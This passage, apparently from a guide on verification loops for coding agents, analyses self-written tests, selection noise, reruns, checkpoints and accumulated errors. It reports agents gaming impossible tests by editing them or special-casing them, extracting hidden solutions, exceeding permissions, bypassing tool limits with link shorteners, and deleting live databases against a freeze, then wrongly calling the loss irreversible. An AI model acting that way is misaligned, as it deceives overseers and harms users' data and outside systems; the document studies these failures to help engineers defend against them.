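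The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. The table compares that rate with the rate for all stages.

| | All stages: passed the hidden tests | Agent's own tests passed: also passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

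The success of the previous stage predicted whether a stage was correct far better than the agent's own tests did. The figures for all stages imply that the agents' tests ended in a pass on about 77% of correct stages and 70% of wrong ones. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that the work was correct by only about 1.1, compared with 20 for the check in the earlier worked example. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the test result made almost no difference, since 68.6% of its stages were correct when its own tests passed and 68.1% when they failed.

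One reason is that agents tend to stop when their tests pass, so most stages end with a pass whether or not the work is right. Another is that a test can cover a requirement but check for the wrong result. In 239 stages with no earlier failure to deal with, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion and its tests passed, but the stage failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and missed cases or partial work caused 24.3%.

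Unfair hidden tests could produce the same pattern, as they did on parts of SWE-bench. To check for this, Wang, Wu and colleagues examined the first failed expectation in each of a sample of 60 such stages. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations and implied 12, and the other 14 followed from the agent's starting code.

Some mistakes are nearly impossible to find with a test based on the agent's own code. In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests could not compile, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong inputs or outputs. If an agent gives a function the wrong name, its own test will call the function by that name and pass.

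Agents also usually dismissed failing tests as unrelated to their work or older than it, doing so in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test. The agent had run the same test on its starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages, though this would have shown whether the failure was old. Many of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

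In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Three language models labelled the recorded runs to produce these counts, and a researcher who independently labelled a sample agreed with them in 56 of 60 cases. Agents can often repair the errors they find, but their tests seldom recheck earlier stages, and the errors remain in later ones. On average, agents passed the first stage of 62.7% of tasks but completed only 28.5% of whole features.

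### Testing a stand-in

A test with the correct expected answer is no use if it runs the wrong part of the program. Suppose the agent writes a new delivery calculation and tests it thoroughly, but the checkout page still uses the old one. Every test passes even though customers see no change.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which a simulated user gradually adds requirements. In the main version, the user also reports problems, and the agent gets up to two chances per stage to fix them. Of the 732 runs, 263 still ended in failure. In 198 of those (75.3%), the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a stand-in instead.

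In one case, an agent tested an internal routine that merged data. The routine worked, but the live service kept using the old behaviour. Another model often checked a custom example or a helper function when the user had complained about the program's default output. For 57 of the 263 failures, the researchers identified the main cause as new code that the real interface never used.

The researchers applied this label only to failed runs, so the 75.3% doesn't show how often successful agents skipped the same checks. It does show that agents often didn't test something even after a user explicitly complained about it. Only 15.4% of the failed stages that could be followed were fully correct within two revisions.

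Programmers sometimes deliberately replace parts of a program with simple stand-ins, called mocks, so that testing a checkout page, for example, doesn't charge a real card. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks. The more of the program a test replaces, the less it can show about whether the real parts work together.

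### Writing more tests does not fix more bugs

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found little sign that agents that write more tests solve more tasks on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. This is some evidence against self-written tests being a strong check, since agents that write more of them should then solve more tasks.

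Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions to encourage or discourage test writing in four models, and compared each model with its own earlier runs. The agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

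The test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them. An agent may therefore use a "test" mainly to see what the program does. This can help it find a bug, but it isn't a reliable basis for accepting the fix. SWE-bench projects also have tests written by people, which the agents could run, so new tests could add less there than they would for a new feature.

### Using other attempts' tests

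The tests an agent writes are more useful for judging attempts other than its own. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task. Each run produced a patch and two sets of tests, one meant to expose the reported bug and the other to catch damage to behaviour that already worked.

Kozuchi then tests every patch with the tests from every run. For each run's tests, a patch's score is 0.3 times the share of bug tests it passes plus 0.7 times the share of regression tests it passes. Its final score is the average across all runs. The researchers gave bug tests less weight because they are less reliable and agents write few of them. If the best patches tie, Kozuchi submits the shortest.

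| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One run, average of eight | 339 |
| Each run's own tests (estimate) | 346 |
| A simple ordering by patch size | 362 |
| Every run's tests on every patch | 376 |
| The best patch every time | 408 |

Choosing a patch by each run's own tests was barely better than picking a run at random, and worse than ranking the patches by size alone. Testing across runs closed a little over half of the gap between an average run and the best available patch. It scored 374 rather than 376 in the official evaluation.

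The voucher example shows why other runs' tests help. Suppose three of eight runs read the request correctly and the other five each misread it differently. Every patch passes its own run's tests, so those tests can't distinguish the correct patches from the wrong ones. When the system runs all eight sets of tests on every patch, each correct patch passes the sets from three runs, while each wrong patch passes only its own. The correct patches pass the most sets even though most runs misread the request, because the wrong runs don't agree with one another.

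Bahrami and colleagues' result is less clear-cut than it looks from the totals. On 304 of the 495 issues with usable results, at least two different patches tied for the best score, and patch length decided between them. The regression tests, which count most, could also include tests the agent had picked from the project's existing suite. On a new feature with no such tests, the method would depend more on the agents' own expectations. It also needs eight runs per issue, and the researchers ran a set of tests on a patch 21,635 times in all.

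### Errors that all the runs share

If the five mistaken runs had all misread the voucher request in the same way, each wrong patch would have passed five sets of tests and each correct one only three, so the system would have chosen a wrong patch. On 92 of the 500 SWE-bench issues, none of the eight Kozuchi runs produced a correct patch, so no method of choosing among them could have found one.

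Researchers have long known that separately written programs can fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages, and obtained 48 versions that passed an initial set of 200 tests. On a million random inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent.

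Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Under the specification, the program must determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Code with this mistake would pass a test from any other run that made the same mistake.

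Faulty versions often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they came from different agent programs or were written in different programming languages. This happened in 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent programs.

Combining versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. But much of the original average came from one version with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Voting removed the unusual errors but not the one that versions shared. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs each on average, close to the 419 inputs on which versions in each language failed together.

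Using different models makes shared errors less likely but doesn't eliminate them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied solutions by twelve models to 224 contest-style problems. Taking the majority answer from five solutions raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. The figure fell below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model, as Kozuchi's patches and tests do.

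## What happens when many attempts are selected against the same check?

With enough attempts, a loop that keeps whatever passes its check will keep bad changes along with good ones. These include useless changes that scored well by chance, wrong changes that passed an unreliable test, and changes that satisfy the tests without doing the task. This happens even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the check, because the loop keeps any change that passes and discards the rest.

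### A hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose an agent in a keep-if-better loop such as autoresearch tries 100 changes to a model, and none has any effect. The scores still differ because training involves chance, such as the order of the training data. The loop scores the original code once and each change once, and each score has independent noise of the same size.

The loop keeps a change only if it beats the best score so far. Suppose it tries 100 useless changes, so scores differ only by chance. The first change beats the original half of the time. The second must be the best of three scores, which has a 1 in 3 chance, and the hundredth must be the best of 101. These chances add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, so the loop keeps about four useless changes. Its best score is about 2.5 standard deviations better than the true score. About two of the four changes come in the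 first ten experiments, so the log resembles that of a real project with early successes and diminishing returns.

A lucky score also makes the agent more likely to reject real improvements. At the start, an improvement worth one standard deviation has a 76% chance of beating the original's score. Once the best score is 2.5 standard deviations too high, the same improvement has only a 7% chance of beating it. Scoring the current best version again, and using the new score as the one to beat, would remove this kind of luck and take only one extra run.

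The larger autoresearch run kept 29 of 276 experiments, far more than the five or so that noise alone would produce. But noise could still account for many of the 29. After a large real improvement, the score to beat is again a single measurement rather than the luckiest of many, so the next few useless changes have a good chance of beating it. If six large improvements were spread evenly among 270 changes that did nothing, the loop would also keep about 29. Many changes to a working model make it worse, and those would be less likely to be kept by luck, but the number of kept changes still doesn't show how many were real improvements.

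### Measured gains and real gains

Rescoring doesn't help when a version does well because a small set of evaluation questions happens to suit it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much this exaggerates progress. They had language models, mostly small Qwen models, rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

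In the main study, which was planned in advance, loops that selected on 16 questions ended with scores on those questions 13 to 20 percentage points above their accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. This is roughly the expected improvement, since using sixteen times as many questions reduces the noise to a quarter. On a task about bank customers' queries, the loops with 16 questions raised their scores on those questions by 12.5 points, while their accuracy on the 600 hardly changed.

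The exaggeration depends on how much the candidates really differ. If their true effects have a standard deviation of *s* and the noise has a standard deviation of *e*, then in a simple model with normal distributions, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If the two are equal, half of the lead is real. If none of the changes does anything, *s* is zero and none of the lead is real. Hu and Tang found that, with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real.

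Loops that start from something good are especially prone to this because few changes can improve it. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that already worked well, loops with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On the 600 questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't help. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain on the question-classifying task by 7 to 12 points. Requiring the winner to win again on a second half of the questions gave no clear benefit. This may be because the current version's lucky score is already hard to beat. Keep-if-better can also be a good way to search. On the 18 machine-learning tasks in *FML-bench* (2026), a simple version of it nearly matched the best of the more elaborate methods.

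A loop can make real progress while its own score overstates that progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. They tested instructions rather than code, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a loop picks the best of several noisy scores.

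### Research agents on fresh data

Improvements found by agents that do machine-learning research have carried over to fresh data much better than these results might suggest. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus agents edit training code on eight datasets, sometimes for several hundred experiments. One task was to train a language model and score it in bits per byte, as autoresearch does. The agents could see a validation score but not the validation data. On all eight datasets, performance on separate held-out data closely followed the validation score.

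The size of the validation sets probably explains much of the difference. Most contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy varies with the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points for 16 examples and 0.4 points for 5,000.

Bertran and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It did at least as well on all eight datasets. A keep-or-revert decision gives the agent the same single bit of information, and this makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting, which here means fitting the quirks of the validation data:

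1. Suppose the agent tries up to 50 models and stops after seven improvements, counting the first model as one. There are about 14 million possible sequences of answers that end in a seventh improvement.
2. Once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to one particular model. The validation data can therefore influence the result only by selecting one of those 14 million models.
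3. A random set of 5,000 examples is very unlikely to give a badly wrong accuracy for any one model. The margin needed to cover many models grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

With 95% confidence, the validation accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh. The margin only doubles, even though it covers 14 million possibilities by then. The gaps the researchers observed were at most 1.9 points.

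The result was very different when they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some agents trained their models on those examples, so protecting the scoring code is not enough if the training code can read the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. A fresh agent that received a short description of the method, but no validation data, failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. It also failed on 6 of the other 64. Rebuilding a result from a short description is therefore a useful test of whether a gain is real.

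*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a larger problem. It tested agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions in building predictive models. An agent normally submits the solution with its best validation score. Choosing by the score on the competition's test data instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can choose this way in a real competition, and part of the gap may be luck, because picking the highest test score also selects for noise.

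To find the cause, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier setup, in which agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, with a system that fixed the data once, hid the answers from the agents and did all the scoring itself. The table shows the average percentage of competitors that each system would have beaten on 30 competitions.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
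|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own work | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed data and outside scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With outside scoring, it made little difference whether the system picked the final solution using the data used throughout the search or new data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the agents had not been memorising their validation data. Selection had favoured lucky splits of the data and faulty scores. In some runs, a bug in an agent's scoring code produced a perfect score, which no later solution could beat. The comparison changed the fixed data and the outside scoring together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

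These studies test on fresh data from the same source. They don't show whether a change that helps a small model in a five-minute run would also help a larger model that trains for a week. A loop that selects changes using short runs could overfit to the run length even with unlimited validation data.

### Rerunning a test until it passes

Rerunning a flaky test also lets wrong changes pass by luck, and how often this happens depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose that half of all attempts are correct, that a correct change passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%, and that runs are independent.

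| Rule | Correct changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test once | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Rerun up to five times and accept the first pass | Over 99.9% | 41% | 71% |
| Run it five times and accept if at least three pass | 99.1% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

Some reruns are still legitimate. In August 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguished a check that rejected the code from one that never properly ran. A test run may time out because the machine is overloaded, or may test an old copy of the code. Neither outcome is evidence about the change. Repeating the check is justified when there is a record that the code and the check were identical each time and only the environment differed.

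The monograph recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for checks that cannot be shown to have run on the intended code. In that case, the loop should run the check again and leave the change alone. With only "pass" and "fail" verdicts, a loop would revert correct work whenever a machine broke down. The loop should also record every run and never carry a pass over to a later version of the code, however small the difference.

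Builds that developers choose to rerun often have unreliable results. The monograph cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran 3.2% of automatic builds on unchanged code. About 68% of those builds changed their result. Developers presumably rerun the builds they already suspect, so the rate for all builds could be far lower.

The rules of several recent benchmarks make this distinction. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) allows a retry after a failed launch or a crashed check, keeps the original record, and does not retry a valid patch because it is wrong. *CheckerBench* (2026) allows at most two extra attempts after an infrastructure failure. An agent could still cause a failure to try to get another attempt, so *InfraBench* (2026) allows retries without penalty only for faults that occur before the agent starts work. After that, any damage the agent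 does counts against it.

A low retry limit loses little when the fault is brief. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) let a system repeat certain failed operations twice, after waits of one and two seconds. The retries worked in every run where a temporary fault triggered them, but both failed in all 101 runs where the fault that triggered them was lasting.

### When only cheating can pass

Repeated runs can average out noise, but they can't expose a change that passes every time for the wrong reason. Stronger selection on a flawed score can even make the results worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2022) that selected a language model's answers by a learned score and measured their quality separately. As selection got stronger, the learned score kept rising, but quality rose at first, then fell.

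*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents exploit tests that no honest solution can pass. The researchers had a language model alter existing tests to contradict the task description. In one version of each task, the model changed a single expected answer. In the other, it added a test with the same input as an existing one but a different expected answer. The researchers made both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming-contest problems.

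The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent that passed had therefore disobeyed them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, gave different answers to repeated calls, or made comparisons succeed whatever the values were. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods.

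A pass doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. Programmers often treat existing tests as part of the specification, and an agent may do the same. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting that the task had asked it to replace, and justified this as "backward compatibility". But the resulting code still does something other than what the user asked for.

A reverting loop can make rare exploits common among accepted changes. Suppose an agent exploits the tests in 5% of its attempts at an impossible task. Every honest attempt fails, so the loop reverts it. Over 20 independent attempts, the loop has a 64% chance of accepting a change, and any change it accepts is an exploit.

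An agent's repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. If each submission had carried a separate 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have brought the cheating rate to 98%. Whether an agent cheats seems to depend mostly on the model, the task and the instructions, so further attempts raise the rate less than independent ones would.

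These rates don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution is possible. Impossible tests are also not purely artificial, since OpenAI's reviewers found SWE-bench tests that required details missing from the task description. A loop that keeps only changes that pass such a test will favour changes that get around it.

### Instructions, access and a way to stop

Small changes to the setup had large effects in *ImpossibleBench*. All the rates in this table are for tasks with contradictory tests.

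| Change to the setup | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
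| An option to stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape its code around the test. This nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on contest problems, but instructions alone reduced it much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

The option to stop let the agent submit a phrase to ask for a person, which ended the run immediately. Without it, the agent had to keep working after each failure. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the OpenAI models. In a reverting loop, it adds an outcome other than passing or trying again, much like an "indeterminate" verdict for a check that didn't run.

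Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating to nearly zero, although the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test.

Zhong and colleagues also used other language models to detect the cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. A monitor loses much of its value if the loop retries after each warning. If it catches 65% of exploits and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of three exploits gets past it is 73%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore advises sending suspicious runs to a person, because retrying until the warnings stop selects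 for cheating that the monitor misses.

### Newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025, but later ones still exploit tests. *Reward Hacking*, an independent summary of the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives cheating rates on another set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them without special instructions and on 20.0% with instructions against cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Because the two sets of problems differ, these figures don't show how much models have improved since 2025.

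Agents also cheat on tasks that aren't designed to be impossible. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the highest figure counts cheating as success, and that excluding attempts with cheating removed too much data for a useful estimate. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

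OpenAI has since measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that the later GPT-6 Astra never did. But a model can stay within its permissions and still write code that games a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic says that reducing this kind of cheating during training becomes harder as models advance.

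The rates vary so much with the model, the instructions and the access that a published figure is a poor guide to any particular loop. A team can measure its own loop's rate by planting contradictory tests in a few tasks, running the loop as usual, and counting how many of those tasks end with an accepted change.

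## What can a revert not undo?

A revert restores only what the checkpoint saved, which for most coding agents means some of the project's files. It does not undo sent emails, payments or changes to a live database. Reverting also gets harder the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, because later code and stored records come to depend on it.

### What checkpoints save

Claude Code backs up a file before the agent changes it with one of three editing tools. According to Anthropic, rewinding restores the files the agent modified with these tools and deletes the ones it created. Rewinding generally doesn't undo the effects of shell commands, and it doesn't undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. If an agent renames a function across 60 files with one shell command, a rewind may leave the new name in all 60.

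Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, saves a copy of a file each time the agent changes it with a built-in tool. According to its *Checkpoints*, Kiro doesn't track changes made by shell commands or by MCP tools, which connect an agent to other software. Restoring a checkpoint also discards the conversation after that point.

Replit, a website where people build and run apps with an agent, saves much more. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists all project files, installed packages, settings, the conversation and the database contents. But a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and then only the development database, which the agent uses while building the app. The production database, which holds real customers' data, needs a separate restore.

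| What a restore covers | Claude Code | Kiro | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Files changed by shell commands | Generally not | No | Yes, within the project |
| The conversation | Separate option | Yes | Yes |
| Development database | No | No | Only if selected |
| Production database | No | No | Separate procedure |

Restoring only part of a system can leave it worse than before. Suppose an agent working on an online shop renames a database column from `price` to `net_price` and updates the code to match. A rewind restores the old code, which looks for a `price` column that no longer exists. Every page that shows a price now fails, although the shop worked before the rewind. AgentRewind has a similar limit because it restores only the conversation and the project folder.

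A restore can also destroy good work. If a user edits a file by hand after Kiro has saved its copy, restoring that copy erases the user's edits. Before version 2.1.216, a Claude Code rewind wrote and deleted through links, which are entries in one folder that lead to files stored elsewhere, so it could affect files that the user thought were out of reach. Rewinds now skip links and report how many paths they skipped.

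### Effects outside the project

No file checkpoint covers what an agent does to other people's systems, and the agent often can't reverse it by other means:

- **Messages.** The agent can send a correction, but people may already have read the first email and acted on it.
- **Remote services.** Someone has to cancel an order with a supplier through the supplier's own system, if the supplier allows it.
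- **Deleted data.** Lost records come back only from a backup, which lacks everything that changed after somebody made it.
- **Money.** A shop can refund a card payment, but it can't recover what a failed attempt cost in computing.
- **Secrets.** The owner of a published password can replace it, but can't make whoever copied it forget what they used it to read.

These effects undermine the case for making many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing something irreversible, a loop that makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Discarding the failed code doesn't lower that chance, because the damage happens before the check runs.

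### Agents on live systems

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that it did.

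The data was recovered, so the agent was wrong to call the loss irreversible. A user who believed the agent would have given up on months of work. The freeze failed because the agent could still access the database, whatever its instructions were. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, which protects live data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

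A backup gives no protection if the agent can delete it too. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that a Cursor agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and says the agent also deleted the backups. Smith's account is a post on a programmers' community site, so the claim about the backups is less certain than the deletion of the database.

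Agents have also acted on websites that had nothing to do with their users. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
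- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal and says that it notified each agency. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Resetting the agent's files could not remove even these small effects, because once a form reaches someone else's computer, its removal depends on the people who run that computer.

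### Making attempts cheap again

An agent can try changes freely only if failed attempts have no lasting effects. A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent works, can restore that condition. If the sandbox has no network connection and holds only a copy of the project, the agent can delete every file in it without harming anyone, and the loop can discard the sandbox after each attempt.

Tests in a sandbox without network access are less realistic, because the agent can't install a missing package or find out how a payment company's system really responds. Programmers can put mocks of outside services in the sandbox, but they have to write and update them. Allowing access to a few approved addresses is a compromise. Programmers have to enforce that restriction outside the agent's reach, because Claude got around the limits on the fetching tool in Anthropic's evaluations.

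An agent that changes data needs a separate copy of the database for each attempt, which it can alter and then discard. The copy must have its own password, and the agent must not hold the password for the original. Copying takes time and storage. Ten parallel attempts on a 200-gigabyte database need up to two terabytes, although some databases save space by storing only the differences between copies. A full copy also contains customers' personal details and needs the same protection as the original. Invented data avoids the privacy problem, but it may lack the unusual old records that would have exposed a mistake.

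Some steps eventually have to happen in the real world, and a person can approve those. If a person spends two minutes approving a step in each of 20 attempts, that takes 40 minutes, which may be more than the agent saves. If the attempts run on copies and the person approves only the release of the accepted change, approval takes two minutes in total. The system can also hold outgoing emails and payments in a queue until then. The agent must be unable to take the step without approval. Lemkin's agent proceeded without human approval despite an explicit instruction not to.

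### A rounding error found forty changes later

A sandbox protects everything outside it from attempts that fail the check, but a faulty change that passes still becomes part of the program.

Suppose the online shop gives members a 5% discount, rounded to the nearest penny, but the agent's code rounds it down. On a £9.99 order, 5% is 49.95p, so the discount should be 50p, but the code gives 49p. The tests use orders of £20, £40 and £60, where the discount is a whole number of pence, so they pass and the loop commits the change.

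If somebody had tried a £9.99 order that afternoon, the agent could have reverted the change and tried again, losing only a few minutes. Instead, someone notices the error 20 days later, after the shop has accepted forty more changes and taken 10,000 member orders. If all price endings are equally common, the shop has charged a penny too much on half of those orders.

The £50 in overcharges is the small part of the problem. Six of the forty changes use the discount, including those for receipts, refunds and the monthly sales report. One of the six added a "rounding adjustment" because the report kept disagreeing with the accounts. In another, the agent wrote a test and copied the expected discount of 49p from what the program returned. The shop now has three options:

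1. It can reset the code to the state before the error. This takes seconds and throws away all forty later changes.
2. It can have Git reverse the faulty change alone. This removes the members' discount altogether, so the six features that use it break.
3. It can correct the rounding, which is an edit to one line. The test that expects 49p then fails, and a loop that reverts every failure would discard the correct fix. Even after someone corrects the test, the adjustment in the sales report puts affected orders out by a penny in the other direction.

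The third option is the best, but it requires one edit to the discount and a review of six features. None of the options changes the 10,000 stored orders, the receipts or any tax return based on them. Restoring the database to its state 20 days earlier would delete the orders. Somebody has to write a program that finds the wrong amounts, and then decide whether to refund differences of pennies.

A mistake takes more work to fix when more things depend on it, so an error in a page that nothing else uses is about as hard to fix after forty changes as after one. If the agent commits every accepted change, the source of an error stays easy to find. A programmer who has a test for the error can run it on the middle commit, discard half of the candidates, and repeat, which finds the source among 41 commits in at most six runs.

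### Mistakes that stay in the code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures what happens when nobody finds the mistakes. It uses 280 chains of 20 requests each, made from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent gets each request in a new conversation, works on the code left from the previous requests, runs any tests it likes, and submits. Hidden tests then grade the new work and everything before it. The agent never learns the result, and failed work stays in place.

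The ten agents, which used models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the 20-request chains. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. 39% of chains were clean, meaning that the agent never missed a request or broke an earlier test. If each request had an independent 5% chance of failure, 36% of chains would be clean, so the steady accumulation of failures explains most of the decline. Cuadron and Gupta found that a constant failure rate for each model predicted its share of clean chains to within three percentage points.

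Many of the errors were regressions, in which a change breaks something that worked before. A language model labelled 37–55% of the first failures in each chain as regressions, depending on the agent. These labels are only indicative, since two judging models agreed on just 55% of an earlier sample. The hidden tests give a firmer count because they don't rely on a model's judgement. In those tests, 31–45% of first failures broke only earlier behaviour, 49–62% failed only to meet the new request, and 4–8% did both.

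Most regressions broke the agent's own work. Of 1,251 regressions that broke a previously passing test, 1,111 broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are labels that modify how a function behaves. It searched the project's history for anything it needed to preserve and found that the latest commit had just added them. That commit was its own answer to request 8. It concluded that nothing depended on the decorators' existing behaviour, so it redesigned them and broke two tests.

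When its conversation restarts, an agent that reverts failed changes would still have the committed code but not the reasons for it, unless someone had written them down in the project or in a test that the agent can run.

Agents rarely repaired these failures. Only 14–33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and the repairs came within one or two requests. This agrees with the FeatureArc finding that agents seldom notice errors from earlier stages.

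An unnoticed failure also makes the next request harder. Agents failed far more of the requests that followed such a failure, but those requests were often difficult anyway. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' own code.

| Next request failed | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
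| On code with an unnoticed failure | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

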